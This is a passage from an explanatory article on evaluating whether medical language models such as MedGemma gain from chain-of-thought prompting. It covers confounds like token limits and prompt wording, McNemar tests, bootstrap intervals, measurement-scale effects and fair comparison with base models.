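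The MedGemma study gives two versions of its chain-of-thought prompt. One only asks the model to think step by step, while the other also tells it to analyse each option. The second version makes the model more likely to start its reply with "A)", and four analyses may not fit into 256 tokens. The same wording might do no harm with a higher token limit and a marked final answer.

Examples can even reverse the sign of the gap. When Sadanandan and Behzadan put three solved questions in MedGemma's prompt, its direct score fell from 47.6% to 35.7% and its chain-of-thought score only from 41.9% to 40.8%, so the gap went from −5.7 points to +5.1. The examples seem to have disrupted the model's direct answers, since 76% of those were A. The usual reading of the gap seems less likely, as it would mean that the same model has internalised medical reasoning when the prompt contains no examples but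 depends on being prompted to reason when it contains three.

The evaluator also has to decide how many chains to sample for each question. A single chain can go wrong at an early step, so researchers often sample several and take the most common answer. Sadanandan and Behzadan describe such a test with MedGemma but report no result from it.

Chu and colleagues used a more selective method with their legal model. Whenever the model gave low probability to the words of a reasoning step, they had it write the step again, and if no version was good enough, they kept the most probable one. On one legal dataset, a single chain scored 86.7%. Allowing up to five versions of each step raised the score to 90.0% but also increased the average time per question from 8 to 94 seconds.

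The chain-of-thought and direct-answer conditions should get the same number of attempts at each question. If several chains were compared with one direct answer, part of the gain attributed to written reasoning would come from the extra attempts. Direct answers also improve with repetition. When MedGemma answered 1,000 questions with the options in four different orders, the majority answer was right 49.0% of the time, compared with an average of 45.1% for a single order.

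### Has MedGemma internalised medical reasoning?

In Sadanandan and Behzadan's tests, the 4-billion-parameter model did best with option scoring, reaching 51.8%. The 27-billion-parameter version reached 64.5% on 1,000 of the questions. The researchers conclude that the models know more than their written replies show. That is reasonable, but a model can know an answer without internalised reasoning, especially on MedMCQA. *MedLLM* (2026), which introduces a small medical model, classes MedMCQA as a test of knowledge recall.

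The study's "answer-only" condition gave the model the question and options with no instruction, so it could reply freely. This condition scored 43.0%. Compared with that, the instruction to reason lowered accuracy by only 1.1 points, which could easily be chance, while the request for just a letter raised it by 4.6 points. If MedGemma often wrote out its reasoning in the free replies, the output limit and the first-letter rule could have lowered that score too. The study doesn't report the length of the free replies or of the direct ones, which had the same 256-token limit and could also have contained reasoning.

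When Sadanandan and Behzadan rearranged the answer options, MedGemma's answer changed 59.1% of the time on average. Taken at face value, this is strong evidence against internalised clinical reasoning, because a model that had inferred candidiasis from the symptoms should choose it wherever it appears in the list.

The scores behind that figure are odd, though. Moving every option along by one place cut accuracy to 20.2%, which is worse than guessing, while rearranging only the wrong options left it at exactly 47.6%. A scoring program that still counted the old letter as correct would produce roughly this pattern. So would a model that repeated the same letter whatever the order, but such a model couldn't have averaged 45.1% in the four-order test, where the researchers converted each answer back to the original order. A scoring error therefore seems more likely, and someone could check,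 because the study's code is public. The result doesn't support the suggestion about internalised reasoning in either case.

MedGemma's developers report much higher scores. According to the *MedGemma 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), the original 4-billion-parameter model scores 55.7% on MedMCQA, which is higher than any result Sadanandan and Behzadan obtained from it. The difference is larger on PubMedQA, where the model reads a research abstract and answers yes, no or maybe:

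| PubMedQA | Developers' score | Sadanandan and Behzadan's score |
|---|---|---|
| MedGemma, 4 billion parameters | 73.4% | 45.8% |
| MedGemma, 27 billion parameters | 77.2% | 38.2% |

The developers used 500 questions and Sadanandan and Behzadan used 1,000, but that is unlikely to explain differences of 28 and 39 points. Sadanandan and Behzadan's set-up evidently elicited much less of the models' ability. The output limit may have lowered the larger model's score the most, since the model card, Google's *medgemma 4b pt*, describes that model as "optimized for inference-time computation", which usually means writing at length before answering. The developers' scores may somewhat overstate the models' ability, because the developers tuned their prompts by hand and note that changing a prompt sometimes had a significant effect.

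Sadanandan and Behzadan refer to the model's extensive training on medical text, but the *MedGemma Technical Report* (2025) explains that the developers added no text-only medical data when they continued the small model's pretraining. They added such data later, as nearly 400,000 questions, 182,806 of them from MedMCQA's training set. Training for this exam could explain a good direct score even if the model has no general ability to reason about patients.

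MedGemma is a modified version of Gemma 3, a general model that Sadanandan and Behzadan didn't test. Gemma 3 might lose just as much from the same chain-of-thought prompt. If it did, medical training couldn't have made the gap negative.

The study supports asking the small MedGemma for just the letter, or using option scoring, when running it with these prompts and a 256-token limit. It leaves open whether the model reasons internally, and a few small checks would help settle that.

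If the researchers kept the replies, they could first count how many of the 750 newly wrong ones hit the token limit. They could then repeat the chain-of-thought condition with a limit of several thousand tokens, a marked final answer and the developers' own prompt. If the score rose clearly above 47.6%, the original set-up had produced the negative gap. If it stayed below, written reasoning does hurt this model, and the researchers could next run Gemma 3 in the same way. The result would start to favour internalised reasoning only if written reasoning improved Gemma's score but did not improve MedGemma's when MedGemma had complete replies and forced direct answers.

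### Prompted reasoning and built-in modes

Telling a model with a reasoning mode to think step by step may be a poor substitute for turning that mode on. *PetriBench* (Koussios, Jäger and colleagues, 2026) tested this with puzzles about Petri nets, diagrams that engineers use to model systems in which several things happen at once. A Petri net has places that hold counters, and transitions that remove counters from some places and add them to others. A transition can fire only if the places it removes counters from hold enough of them. One type of question asks how many different arrangements of counters can arise within a given number of steps. The prompt contains everything needed to answer, so the model doesn't have to recall any facts about the system.

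The researchers tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on a random quarter of their 4,800 questions. They either turned its reasoning mode off or set it to medium effort, and prompted it with or without an instruction to reason step by step. Guessing would score about 25%.

| Prompt | Mode off | Medium effort |
|---|---|---|
| No instruction to reason | 24.2% | 56.1% |
| Instruction to reason step by step | 25.7% | 54.3% |

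The mode raised accuracy by about 30 points, while the instruction made no clear difference in either setting. With the mode off, the model could still write long derivations, some longer than its reasoning with the mode on. But these derivations often stated intermediate counts without working them out, and then used those counts in later steps.

GPT-5.6 Sol needs a great deal of written reasoning, but with the mode switched off, the chain-of-thought prompt failed to produce any that was useful. An evaluator comparing the two prompts would therefore find a gap of only 1.5 points, which would usually be taken to mean that the model hardly needs written reasoning. Both scores are close to chance, which should warn the evaluator against that conclusion.

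Chain-of-thought scores also depend on the effort setting. On the hardest third of the questions, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 31.3% at medium effort, 59.8% at high and 77.8% at the next setting up. Anyone publishing a gap between direct and chain-of-thought scores should therefore state which setting they used. Medical exam questions usually need far less step-by-step tracking than these puzzles, so the differences between settings are likely to be smaller there.

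### How fine-tuning can damage written reasoning

A specialised model may also reason badly in writing because of its training. Developers may have fine-tuned it on thousands of questions followed immediately by short answers, with no examples of the reasoning in between.

Lobo, Agarwal and Lakkaraju (2024), in *On the Impact of Fine-Tuning on Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, measured the effect in GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and a compressed version of Llama-3-8B. They fine-tuned copies of each model on medical exam questions, common-sense questions or the GSM8K word problems. The training answers included reasoning only for GSM8K, where training on bare answers hadn't improved accuracy. They then tested the original and fine-tuned models with and without chain-of-thought.

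Fine-tuning often lowered chain-of-thought accuracy, most of all in Llama, the smallest of the three models. On GSM8K, all three did worse with chain-of-thought after fine-tuning than before. The direct accuracy of the two GPT models improved on most of the tests. Both kinds of change can reduce the gap, which is chain-of-thought accuracy minus direct accuracy. For example, if a model's direct accuracy rose from 60% to 68% and its chain-of-thought accuracy fell from 70% to 66%, the gap would go from 10 points to −2. An evaluator who saw only the new gap would miss that the model's written reasoning had got worse.

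Llama's replies to a question about a man with a painful eye and blurred vision show what the damage can look like. The original model worked through his age, job, contact lenses and medical history in six steps. It made errors, describing a photograph that the prompt only mentioned and arguing for one diagnosis before giving the letter of another. But the fine-tuned model did little more than restate the pain and blurred vision at each step and add that the condition was serious and needed immediate attention.

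The researchers also stopped the reasoning a quarter, half or three-quarters of the way through and asked for an answer. After fine-tuning on one of the medical sets or on the common-sense set, Llama generally gave the same answer from partial reasoning as from full reasoning more often than before, so the later steps had less influence. Internalised reasoning could explain this result, because the model seems to have settled on its answer without needing the steps, but it wouldn't explain why chain-of-thought accuracy also fell.

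Fine-tuning had little such effect on GPT-3.5 or GPT-4. Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Faithfulness and Accuracy*, a summary of the study for business readers, advises firms in healthcare, finance and law to weigh the benefits of fine-tuning against the possible loss of general reasoning ability.

Ghoshal and colleagues found an even sharper change in Qwen2.5-Coder. They tested the 1.5-billion-parameter model on 164 Python problems, before and after its developer's instruction tuning. Prompting the models to think step by step raised the base model's score by 13.4 points and lowered the tuned model's by 15.2.

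Tuning more than doubled the model's score with the chain-of-thought instruction, from 23.2% of the problems to 49.4%. The score without the instruction rose even more, from 9.8% to 64.6%, so the instruction, which had raised the base model's score, lowered the tuned model's. This reversal is therefore not enough to conclude that tuning ruined the model's written reasoning. The researchers suspect that the tuned model had learned to treat the instruction as a request for explanation, and that the explanation interfered with the code.

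The effect depends on the model. In the tuned Qwen models, the loss shrank to 0.6 points at 7 billion parameters and became a gain of 2.4 points at 14 billion, though neither effect was clearly different from zero. DeepSeek-Coder, which is similar in size to the smallest Qwen, showed no significant effect before or after tuning. Because a program is itself a long piece of writing, these results show how tuning changes a model's response to an instruction, but not how much the model can work out without writing.

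### Chain-of-thought on clinical notes

Hospital records are messier than exam questions, with many abbreviations, numbers and old diagnoses. *Why Chain of Thought Fails in Clinical Text Understanding* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with chain-of-thought in 95 models on 87 clinical text tasks in nine languages, including diagnosing diseases, extracting information and summarising. Averaged over the tasks, 82 of the 95 models scored lower with chain-of-thought. GPT-4o lost 3.5 points, and the largest gain by any model was 2.2. Rewording the prompts in four ways for four of the models didn't change the direction of the effect.

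Most of the listed models are general models, so a negative gap on clinical text can't be specific to medical training. Weaker models also tended to lose more from chain-of-thought than strong ones. This fits badly with the idea that models do without written reasoning because they have mastered the field.

One of several causes the researchers propose is that errors accumulate in long reasoning. When they sorted replies by length, GPT-4o's relative loss grew from about 5% among the shortest to about 15% among the longest. Harder cases also tend to produce longer reasoning, but direct-answer scores on the same cases fell much less, so difficulty probably isn't the whole explanation.

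Another proposed cause is that the reasoning drifts away from the patient's notes. Models lost less when their reasoning mentioned more of the medical concepts in the notes. Numbers, units and abbreviations appeared unusually often in reasoning that led to wrong answers. On three difficult tasks, a judge model found unsupported claims in 7.7% of GPT-4o's replies and in 23% to 28% of those from three other models. A clinical expert who reviewed some of the replies found cases where a model had treated a past condition as current.

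Scoring may have added to the losses. Some extraction tasks give credit only if the model reports an event with all its details, and the scores for question answering and summaries depend on how many words match a reference answer. After a page of reasoning, a model may phrase its final answer differently and lose marks for it. Wu and colleagues also restricted one analysis to models that gave valid replies more than 90% of the time with chain-of-thought, which implies that some models did not.

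The study's published scores also cover six Qwen3 models tested with their built-in reasoning mode on and off. With the mode off, instructing the models to reason step by step changed their scores by between −6.5 and +0.7 points. Switching the mode on without that instruction raised scores by roughly 2 to 6 points. Written reasoning evidently can help with clinical text, at least in these models, but the reasoning produced by a short instruction usually didn't.

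The 95 models include the 27-billion-parameter MedGemma and the general-purpose Gemma 3 of the same size. Chain-of-thought lowered MedGemma's score by 2.6 points and Gemma's by 2.4, so on these tasks medical training seems to have made almost no difference to the gap between direct and chain-of-thought scores.

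## Calculating the gap and comparing it between models

A difference of 0.2 points, like the one between MedGemma and Gemma on clinical notes, is too small to support a conclusion. The hospital's difference of 4 points looks more substantial, with a gap of 6 points for its specialised model (80% to 86%) and 10 points for its general one (50% to 60%). Whether that difference is meaningful depends partly on how many questions the hospital asked and how many answers changed. It also depends on whether percentage points are the right unit, which asking more questions wouldn't settle.

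### Testing each gap

Suppose the hospital asked 1,000 questions, with these results:

| Result | Specialised model | General model |
|---|---|---|
| Right both ways | 760 | 380 |
| Newly right with chain-of-thought | 100 | 220 |
| Newly wrong with chain-of-thought | 40 | 120 |
| Wrong both ways | 100 | 280 |

The gap is the number of newly right answers minus the number of newly wrong ones, divided by the number of questions. That gives (100 − 40) ÷ 1,000, or 6 percentage points, for the specialised model and (220 − 120) ÷ 1,000, or 10 percentage points, for the general one.

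McNemar's test, the usual way to check such a gap against chance, ignores the questions on which writing changed nothing. The specialised model's result changed on 140 questions. If writing made no difference on average, each change would be equally likely to go either way, like a coin toss, so one would expect about 70 in each direction, give or take 6. A split of 100 to 40 is far outside that range. The test statistic is

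(newly right − newly wrong)² ÷ (newly right + newly wrong)

This is 60² ÷ 140 = 25.7 for the specialised model and 100² ÷ 340 = 29.4 for the general one. Chance alone would produce a value above 3.84 only 5% of the time, and a value this high less than one time in a million. Both models would therefore very probably gain from writing out their reasoning on another 1,000 questions of the same kind.

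The test doesn't show why the answers changed. MedGemma's loss on the medical entrance questions gives a value of 44.9, higher than either of the hospital's values, but truncated replies may have caused much of that loss.

The test has several versions. *MameLoshnLM* (2026), which compares a Yiddish model with Llama 3.1 8B, uses the exact version, which calculates the coin-toss probabilities exactly. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, recommend the ordinary or mid-p version instead, because the exact one is too cautious. The choice rarely matters. Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, describes two models 0.46 points apart on 10,042 questions. The probability of a difference at least that large by chance was 4.9% by the ordinary version and 5.4% by the exact one, which are too close to justify different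 conclusions.

An interval is more useful than a verdict. If b answers are newly right and c newly wrong among n questions, the standard error of the gap (its typical chance error) is

√(b + c − (b − c)² ÷ n) ÷ n

The standard error of the gap is 1.17 points for the specialised model and 1.82 points for the general one. Extending 1.96 standard errors either side of each gap gives 95% intervals of 3.7 to 8.3 points for the specialised model and 6.4 to 13.6 points for the general one.

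Readers can't calculate these intervals from studies that publish only the two accuracies, because the intervals also depend on how many answers changed in each direction. On 1,000 questions, a rise from 80% to 86% could come from 60 newly right answers and no newly wrong ones, or from 200 newly right and 140 newly wrong. The standard error is 0.75 points in the first case and 1.83 in the second.

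Small tests are especially risky for claims about internalised reasoning, because with few enough questions almost any model would show no significant gain from chain-of-thought. If the hospital had asked only 100 questions and got the same percentages, the specialised model would have 10 newly right answers and 4 newly wrong ones, giving a test statistic of 2.6 and an interval from about −1 to 13 points. Someone could accurately report that chain-of-thought made "no significant difference" and then conclude, without good evidence, that the model had internalised medicine.

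To claim that a gap is negligible, an evaluator should decide beforehand what counts as negligible, say 2 points either way, and then check that the gap's whole confidence interval lies within those bounds. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) also fixes its bounds in advance. If writing out the reasoning changes 14% of the answers, as it did for the specialised model, fitting the interval within 2 points either way takes about 1,350 questions, even when the measured gap is zero.

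### Testing the difference between the gaps

The usual reading of the hospital's result requires the general model's gap to be larger than the other model's, so showing that both gaps are clear is not enough. The difference is 10 − 6 = 4 points, and if the two gaps are independent, its standard error is √(1.17² + 1.82²) = 2.16 points. The 95% interval runs from about −0.2 to 8.2, so the data are compatible with no difference and with one twice as large as measured.

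Kotawala gives a formula for the number of questions needed for an 80% chance of detecting an effect of a given size. For effects as large as the hospital's, this is about 300 for the specialised model's gap, 260 for the general model's, and 2,300 for the difference between them. The difference needs more questions because it is smaller than either gap and contains the chance errors of both. A test can therefore be large enough to show that written reasoning helps but much too small to show which model it helps more.

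The two gaps aren't independent, though, because both models answered the same questions. If writing out the reasoning tends to help both models on the same items, such as dosage calculations, an unusually large number of those items would raise both gaps, and part of the error would cancel in the subtraction. Here, the correlation between the two models' changes can determine whether the interval excludes zero. With a correlation of 0.2, the interval would be about 0.2 to 7.8. With a correlation of −0.2, as might happen if writing helped the models on different questions, it would be about −0.6 to 8.6.

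Instead of guessing the correlation, an evaluator can resample the questions, a method known as the bootstrap:

1. Draw 1,000 questions at random from the 1,000, allowing repeats.
2. For each question drawn, take all four results, meaning both models with and without written reasoning.
3. Calculate the two gaps and the difference between them.
4. Repeat this several thousand times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the differences.

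Keeping the four results together accounts for any correlation between the models. *The Limited Impact of Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Mani and colleagues, 2025) used a bootstrap to compare medical models with their base models.

A shortcut gives nearly the same answer. Each model scores +1 on a question if chain-of-thought changed its answer from wrong to right, −1 if it changed from right to wrong, and 0 if correctness stayed the same. Subtracting the specialised model's score from the general model's on each of the n questions gives n differences. Their average is the difference between the two models' gaps, and their standard deviation divided by √n is its standard error. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends using such question-by-question differences whenever two models answer the same test, and considers the bootstrap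 unnecessary in simple cases.

Both methods assume that the questions are drawn independently from a larger pool. Medical tests often ask several questions about one patient, and a model that misreads the case may get them all wrong. The evaluator should then resample whole cases. On one reading test with several questions per passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error.

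The subjects in a test can matter as much as the cases. Kotawala describes two neighbouring models on a leaderboard, 6.6 points apart. If the questions were independent, 432 would have been enough to detect that difference. But much of the difference came from particular subjects, and allowing for that raised the required number to 13,621. If the hospital's 4 points came almost entirely from pharmacology, a test with a different mix of subjects could easily give another result.

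Models also don't always give the same answer twice. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, separates error due to the choice of questions from error due to variation in a model's answers. When two models answer the same questions, variation in their answers is typically the larger source of error, so averaging scores over several answers to each question often makes the comparison much more precise. On a programming test with 164 problems, Wang calculates that two typical models must differ by about 8 points to be distinguished using one answer per problem, but only by 2 to 4 points using averaged scores.

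Averaging the scores is different from taking a majority vote, which can raise accuracy as well as make it less variable. An averaged score can be a fraction, so McNemar's test no longer applies, but the bootstrap and the shortcut still do.

Making the model always choose its most likely token is not a good substitute for averaging many replies to each question. A question that the model would get right 60% of the time then counts as right, and one that it would get right 40% of the time counts as wrong. In one of Miller's examples, this makes the variance three times as high as it would be with averaging.

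### Points, errors and odds

Suppose the hospital asked enough questions to be sure of all four accuracies. It still wouldn't be clear which model gained more, because that depends on the scale:

| Scale | Specialised (80% to 86%) | General (50% to 60%) | Larger gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Percentage points | 6 | 10 | General |
| Share of errors removed | 30% | 20% | Specialised |
| Log-odds | 0.43 | 0.41 | Specialised, slightly |
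| Normal-curve units | 0.24 | 0.25 | General, slightly |

Written reasoning cut the specialised model's errors from 200 to 140, a reduction of 30%, and the general model's from 500 to 400, a reduction of 20%. Log-odds, the natural logarithm of right answers divided by wrong ones, rise from ln(80 ÷ 20) = 1.39 to ln(86 ÷ 14) = 1.82 for the specialised model and from 0 to ln(60 ÷ 40) = 0.41 for the general model. Normal-curve units convert each accuracy to the point on a bell curve's horizontal axis that has that share of the area to its left. Statisticians use these last two scales for much the same purposes, but they rank the two models' gains in opposite order. The differences are small on both scales, so it is sensible to treat the gains as about equal.

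The choice of measure can also change which model appears to benefit more in published research. Ariel and colleagues list claims about which models benefit most from various methods, including training models to follow instructions. With that training, a model with 8 billion parameters gained more in absolute terms, while one with 540 billion eliminated a larger share of its errors.

*On the interpretation of removable interactions* (Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues, 2011) gives the example of a 100 km car trip. Speeding up from 40 to 50 km/h saves 30 minutes, while speeding up from 60 to 70 km/h saves about 14. Both changes add 10 km/h, so whether they are equal depends on whether one cares about speed or time. More data would not settle this, because the measurements are already exact.

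An interaction occurs when the effect of one thing, such as writing out reasoning, depends on another, such as the model. Loftus (1978), in *On interpretation of interactions*, showed that many interactions in memory experiments depend on the measurement scale. Psychologists measure how often people answer correctly to infer how much information is left in memory. More information should mean more correct answers, but nobody knows the exact shape of the curve that connects the two. Loftus applied four plausible curves to one set of invented results, in which forgetting seemed faster in one condition than in another. With two of the curves, forgetting was still faster in that condition. With the third it was equally fast in both, and with the fourth it was slower.

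Accuracy on a medical test is related to reasoning ability in the same way. Going from 80% to 86% may well take more improvement in reasoning than going from 50% to 55%, because the remaining questions are the hard ones. If it takes as much as going from 50% to 60%, writing helped both of the hospital's models equally, and if it takes more, writing helped the specialised model more. The two models are also closer together at the higher scores (86% and 60%) than at the lower ones (80% and 50%), a pattern that Loftus singles out as uninterpretable when progress gets harder towards the top.

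Whether a gap is positive or negative doesn't depend on the scale, as long as higher scores stay higher. For example, if writing out the reasoning lowered the specialised model's accuracy from 80% to 78% and raised the general model's from 50% to 60%, the gaps would have opposite signs on any such scale. Opposite signs are therefore much stronger evidence than a difference in size alone that writing out the reasoning affects the two models differently, provided that a bad prompt or a short output limit didn't cause the negative gap.

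A gap of exactly zero for the specialised model and a positive gap for the general model would also survive. Wagenmakers and colleagues call such a result borderline, because no test can show that an effect is exactly zero.

Psychologists often overlook this. When Wagenmakers and colleagues gave questionnaires to 100 people, mostly psychology students and professors, only four recognised an interaction that a change of scale could remove. Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer (2014), in *Buy three but get only two*, later extended the argument to the other effects in such an experiment and concluded that the smallest of the three is always uninterpretable. The hospital's three effects are the difference between the models, the benefit of writing, and the interaction between them, which is easily the smallest.

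Percentage points still suit the hospital if it wants to know how many more questions each model will get right. The general model gains 100 per thousand and the other gains 60. But these gains don't measure how much reasoning happens inside each model.

### Ceilings and guessing

A model that scores 96% when answering directly can gain at most 4 points from chain-of-thought. The highest achievable score is often below 100% because some answer keys contain mistakes. Specialised models usually start closer to that limit, so they will tend to have smaller gaps in points even if they reason no differently from general models.

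Guessing raises low scores. One can correct for this by assuming that a model either can answer a question or picks one of the four options at random. Under that assumption, the general model can answer a third of the questions directly and 47% with chain-of-thought, while the specialised model can answer 73% and 81%. The gains in log-odds are then 0.56 for the general model and 0.46 for the specialised one. Before the correction, the specialised model's gain was slightly larger, so the number of options in the exam can change which model seems to benefit more from chain-of-thought.

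Wagenmakers and colleagues point out that the scale problem is most visible at ceilings and floors but can also arise in the middle of the range. They suggest checking whether a result holds on several plausible scales, or making the starting points equal. To match starting points, the hospital could find a general model that also scores 80% when it answers directly. If writing out their reasoning raised the general model to 90% and the specialised one to 86%, the general model would have gained more on every scale that preserves the order of scores.

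Another way to equalise the starting points is to give the specialised model harder questions. The evaluator should then use one set of runs to choose the questions and a separate set to measure the gap. Otherwise the selection will favour questions that the model happened to get wrong the first time, and the model will appear to improve on them even if writing out its reasoning doesn't help.

### A false link between the gap and the direct score

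The same kind of error affects studies that compare many models to test whether those with good direct scores gain less from writing. If each model's gap is plotted against its direct score, chance alone makes the fitted line slope downwards, because the gap is the chain-of-thought score minus that same direct score. When a model's direct score is too high by chance, its gap is too small, and when the score is too low, the gap is too large.

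The slope can be steep. Suppose that the models' true direct scores vary with a standard deviation of 5 points, that chance adds an independent error of the same size to every measured score, and that the true gap has nothing to do with the direct score. The expected slope is then

−5² ÷ (5² + 5²) = −0.5

Each extra point of direct accuracy seems to reduce the gain by half a point, although there is no relation. The same effect appears when one column of random numbers is subtracted from another, since the result has a correlation of about −0.7 with the subtracted column. *How to Test the Association Between Baseline Performance Level*, a guide for brain-stimulation researchers, recommends a demonstration with random data to anyone who doubts how strong the effect is.

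Medical researchers have made this mistake too. According to *Assessing the Relationship between the Baseline Value of a Continuous Variable*, many trials of blood-pressure drugs reported that the drugs worked best in patients whose pressure was highest to begin with, but the relation disappeared with more suitable methods. Using percentage changes doesn't help, because the usual test can give false results for those as well (Tu, 2016, *Testing the relation between percentage change and baseline value*).

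The solution is to take the two numbers from different data. Ariel and colleagues took each model's direct accuracy from one prompt template and its gap from another, so that a template that happened to suit a model couldn't affect both. An evaluator can also split the questions, using the odd-numbered ones for the direct score and the even-numbered ones for the gap, so that luck in the choice of questions doesn't affect both numbers in the same way. Chance errors will still flatten the line somewhat, but they will no longer create a downward slope. The ceiling may still cause a real one.

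Suppose a hospital tests ten medical models, picks the one with the highest direct score, and calculates its gap from the same results. That model was probably lucky in the direct condition. Its gap will then look smaller than it is, and the model will seem to have internalised more than the others. Recalculating the gap on new questions would correct this.

### What to report

Publishing the result for every question is most useful, because anyone can then recalculate the other figures. A report that doesn't include these results should give each model's accuracy in each condition, the number of questions, and the numbers of newly right and newly wrong answers. It should report accuracy for both requested and forced direct answers if the evaluator collected them.

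Each gap needs a confidence interval, as does the difference between the gaps. Miller also suggests publishing the correlation between the models' scores. If the questions come in groups, the report should also include the number of groups. *evalci* (2026) is a free Python library that does these paired and grouped calculations on the output of common evaluation programs.

The evaluator should repeat the comparison with several prompts and show the range as well as the average. However, the 24,000 results from running 1,000 questions with 24 prompts aren't independent. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* resamples whole questions, keeping all the rewordings of each one together, and cites a finding that typical evaluations report standard errors 40 to 60% too small.

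If the specialised model's gap is smaller in points but not in log-odds or share of errors removed, the report should mention that next to the main result. For the hospital, an accurate summary would be that written reasoning helped both models and that the general model gained 4 points more (95% interval −0.2 to 8.2), but that the specialised model removed a larger share of its errors.

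## Comparing a specialised model with a general one fairly

Even if the hospital asked enough questions to be sure that written reasoning helps its general model 4 points more than its specialised one, that wouldn't show that medical training caused the difference. The two models may also differ in size, age and design, and any of these can change the gap between direct and chain-of-thought scores. The choice of general model therefore affects how much the comparison shows about medical training.

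### Which general model to choose

| General model | Question it answers | What differs besides the domain training |
|---|---|---|
| The specialised model's own base model | What did the further training change? | Little, except whatever else the developer put into that training |
| Another model of the same size | Which model works best on the available hardware? | Age, design, original training data and instruction training |
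| The best general model on the market | Is a specialised model worth having? | All of these, plus size, price and sometimes search tools |

Only the base model is sure to share the specialised model's layers, and so its limit on how many steps fit into one pass. It also shares everything the specialised model learned before its medical training began. The hospital should therefore test the base model both directly and with chain-of-thought. Its specialised model scores 80% and 86%. Here are three results that the base model might give:

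| Base model, direct | Base model, chain-of-thought | Gap | What the medical training did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 72% | 78% | 6 points | Raised both scores by 8 points |
| 70% | 84% | 14 points | Raised the direct score by 10 points and the chain-of-thought score by 2 |
| 80% | 92% | 12 points | Lowered the chain-of-thought score by 6 points |

If the base model scores 72% with direct answers and 78% with chain-of-thought, its gap was already small before any medical training. If it scores 80% and 92%, training narrowed the gap only by damaging the written reasoning. Lobo and colleagues found that fine-tuning can do this. Scores of 70% and 84% would fit the idea that training taught the model to do internally what it used to write out. Even then, the model might have memorised more medicine or practised more exam questions, since developers usually mix several kinds of material in one round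 of training. A stricter test would also train a second copy of the base model for just as long on non-medical questions in the same format.

Choosing the right base model takes care because developers often release a general model in two versions, one with extra training in following instructions. Buonocore, Russo and colleagues (2026), in *Generalist large language models in a specialized world*, compared Llama 3.1 8B with three medical versions of Llama on 6,696 previously unpublished questions from the Italian medical licensing exam. They found no advantage for the medical versions. But they used the instruction-tuned Llama and list none of the three medical models as instruction-tuned. One of the three, Meditron 3 8B, stood out among models of its size for failing to give a valid option letter. Medical training may have helped these models while weaker instruction-following lowered their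 scores.

Comparisons between models of similar size are useful to a clinic that can run only a small model. *From Small to Large* (2026) found that the 4-billion-parameter MedGemma outperformed three of five small models from other developers on medical questions, and that the 27-billion-parameter version outperformed two larger models, Llama 4 and Mistral Large 3. These results suggest that MedGemma performs well for its size. They don't show that medical training was the reason, because Google's general Gemma models might also have outperformed some of the same models.

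An older base model can instead bias such comparisons against the specialised model. *BRIDGE* (2025), a test of models on clinical text, found that most medical models did worse than their general counterparts, partly because developers had built them on outdated base models. A medical model built on a 2023 general model can score lower than a 2025 general model even if its medical training worked well.

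### Medical models against their own base models

*Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models* (Jeong, Garg et al., 2024) compared seven medical language models with the models they were built from. The models had 7 to 70 billion parameters and came from the Llama 2, Llama 3 and Mistral families, so the results are now mainly of historical interest, but the method is still worth copying.

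They tested each medical model and its base model on up to 13 sets of medical exam and research questions. The medical model won on a set if the 95% interval for its accuracy minus the base model's lay above zero, lost if the interval lay below zero, and tied otherwise. With three solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 12.1% of these comparisons, tied 49.8% and lost 38.2%.

Before each comparison, the researchers chose a prompt for each model separately. They tried all 110 combinations of 11 layouts and ten sets of solved examples on up to 500 practice questions, and used the most accurate one in the test. If a model's developer had recommended a layout, the researchers used it and searched only for the best set of examples.

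In an extended study with ten medical models, Jeong and colleagues showed that a medical model can look better than its general counterpart when both are given the prompt chosen for the medical one. When each model had its own best prompt, Clinical-Camel-70B, a medical version of Llama 2, won on none of 11 question sets and lost on 4. When both models used the prompt that worked best for Clinical-Camel, it won on 6 sets and lost on none. On one of the sets, the two models' best layouts differed mainly in their headings. Clinical-Camel did best with "Question" between double asterisks and followed by an equals sign, and Llama 2 with hash marks and a colon.

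With no solved examples in the prompt, the medical models won 9.0% of comparisons under the fair procedure. That rose to 74.2% when the researchers tuned the prompts only for the medical models and stopped testing whether score differences could be due to chance. Part of the increase comes from dropping the test, because even a lead of a tenth of a point then counts as a win instead of a tie.

Scoring also affected the result. The researchers normally marked a reply wrong if it named more than one option. When they switched to option scoring, the medical models without examples lost 14.6% of contests instead of 34.8%, and won 16.9% instead of 9.0%. Many of the original losses probably came from badly formatted replies. BioMedGPT-LM-7B, which often refused to answer or produced irrelevant text, lost on all eight clinical-note question sets when it replied in its own words, but won on four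 of them with option scoring.

A medical model can also beat its base model because the base model doesn't reply properly. Clinical-Camel beat Llama 2 on seven of the eight clinical-note sets when the prompt contained no examples. But this Llama 2 had no instruction training, while Clinical-Camel's training data included ordinary chatbot conversations. Jeong and colleagues warn that the improvement may therefore look larger than it is. Three sets had notes short enough to leave room for examples in the prompt, and when both models were given examples, Clinical-Camel did not beat Llama 2 on any of these sets.

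Both studies measured only direct answers, so they can't show the size of the gap between direct and chain-of-thought scores. Their results are still evidence about internalised reasoning. If medical training had taught these models to reason internally, their direct scores should usually have risen above those of their base models, and mostly they didn't. Someone repeating the comparison with chain-of-thought would have four scores to compare, and would need to search equally hard for a good prompt for each.

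### MedGemma and Gemma under one prompt

A newer test found a clearer benefit from medical training. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (Buskila, April 2026) compared the 4-billion-parameter versions of MedGemma and Gemma 3 on 1,273 MedQA questions. MedGemma answered 53.3% correctly and Gemma 46.4%, a difference of 6.8 points before rounding. There were 231 questions that only MedGemma got right and 144 that only Gemma did, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance.

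Both models received the same prompt, which described them as medical experts and required only an option letter in a fixed machine-readable format. Buskila ran compressed copies that store each parameter in 4 bits, because small clinics can run these on their own computers. Compression may have reduced one model's accuracy more than the other's.

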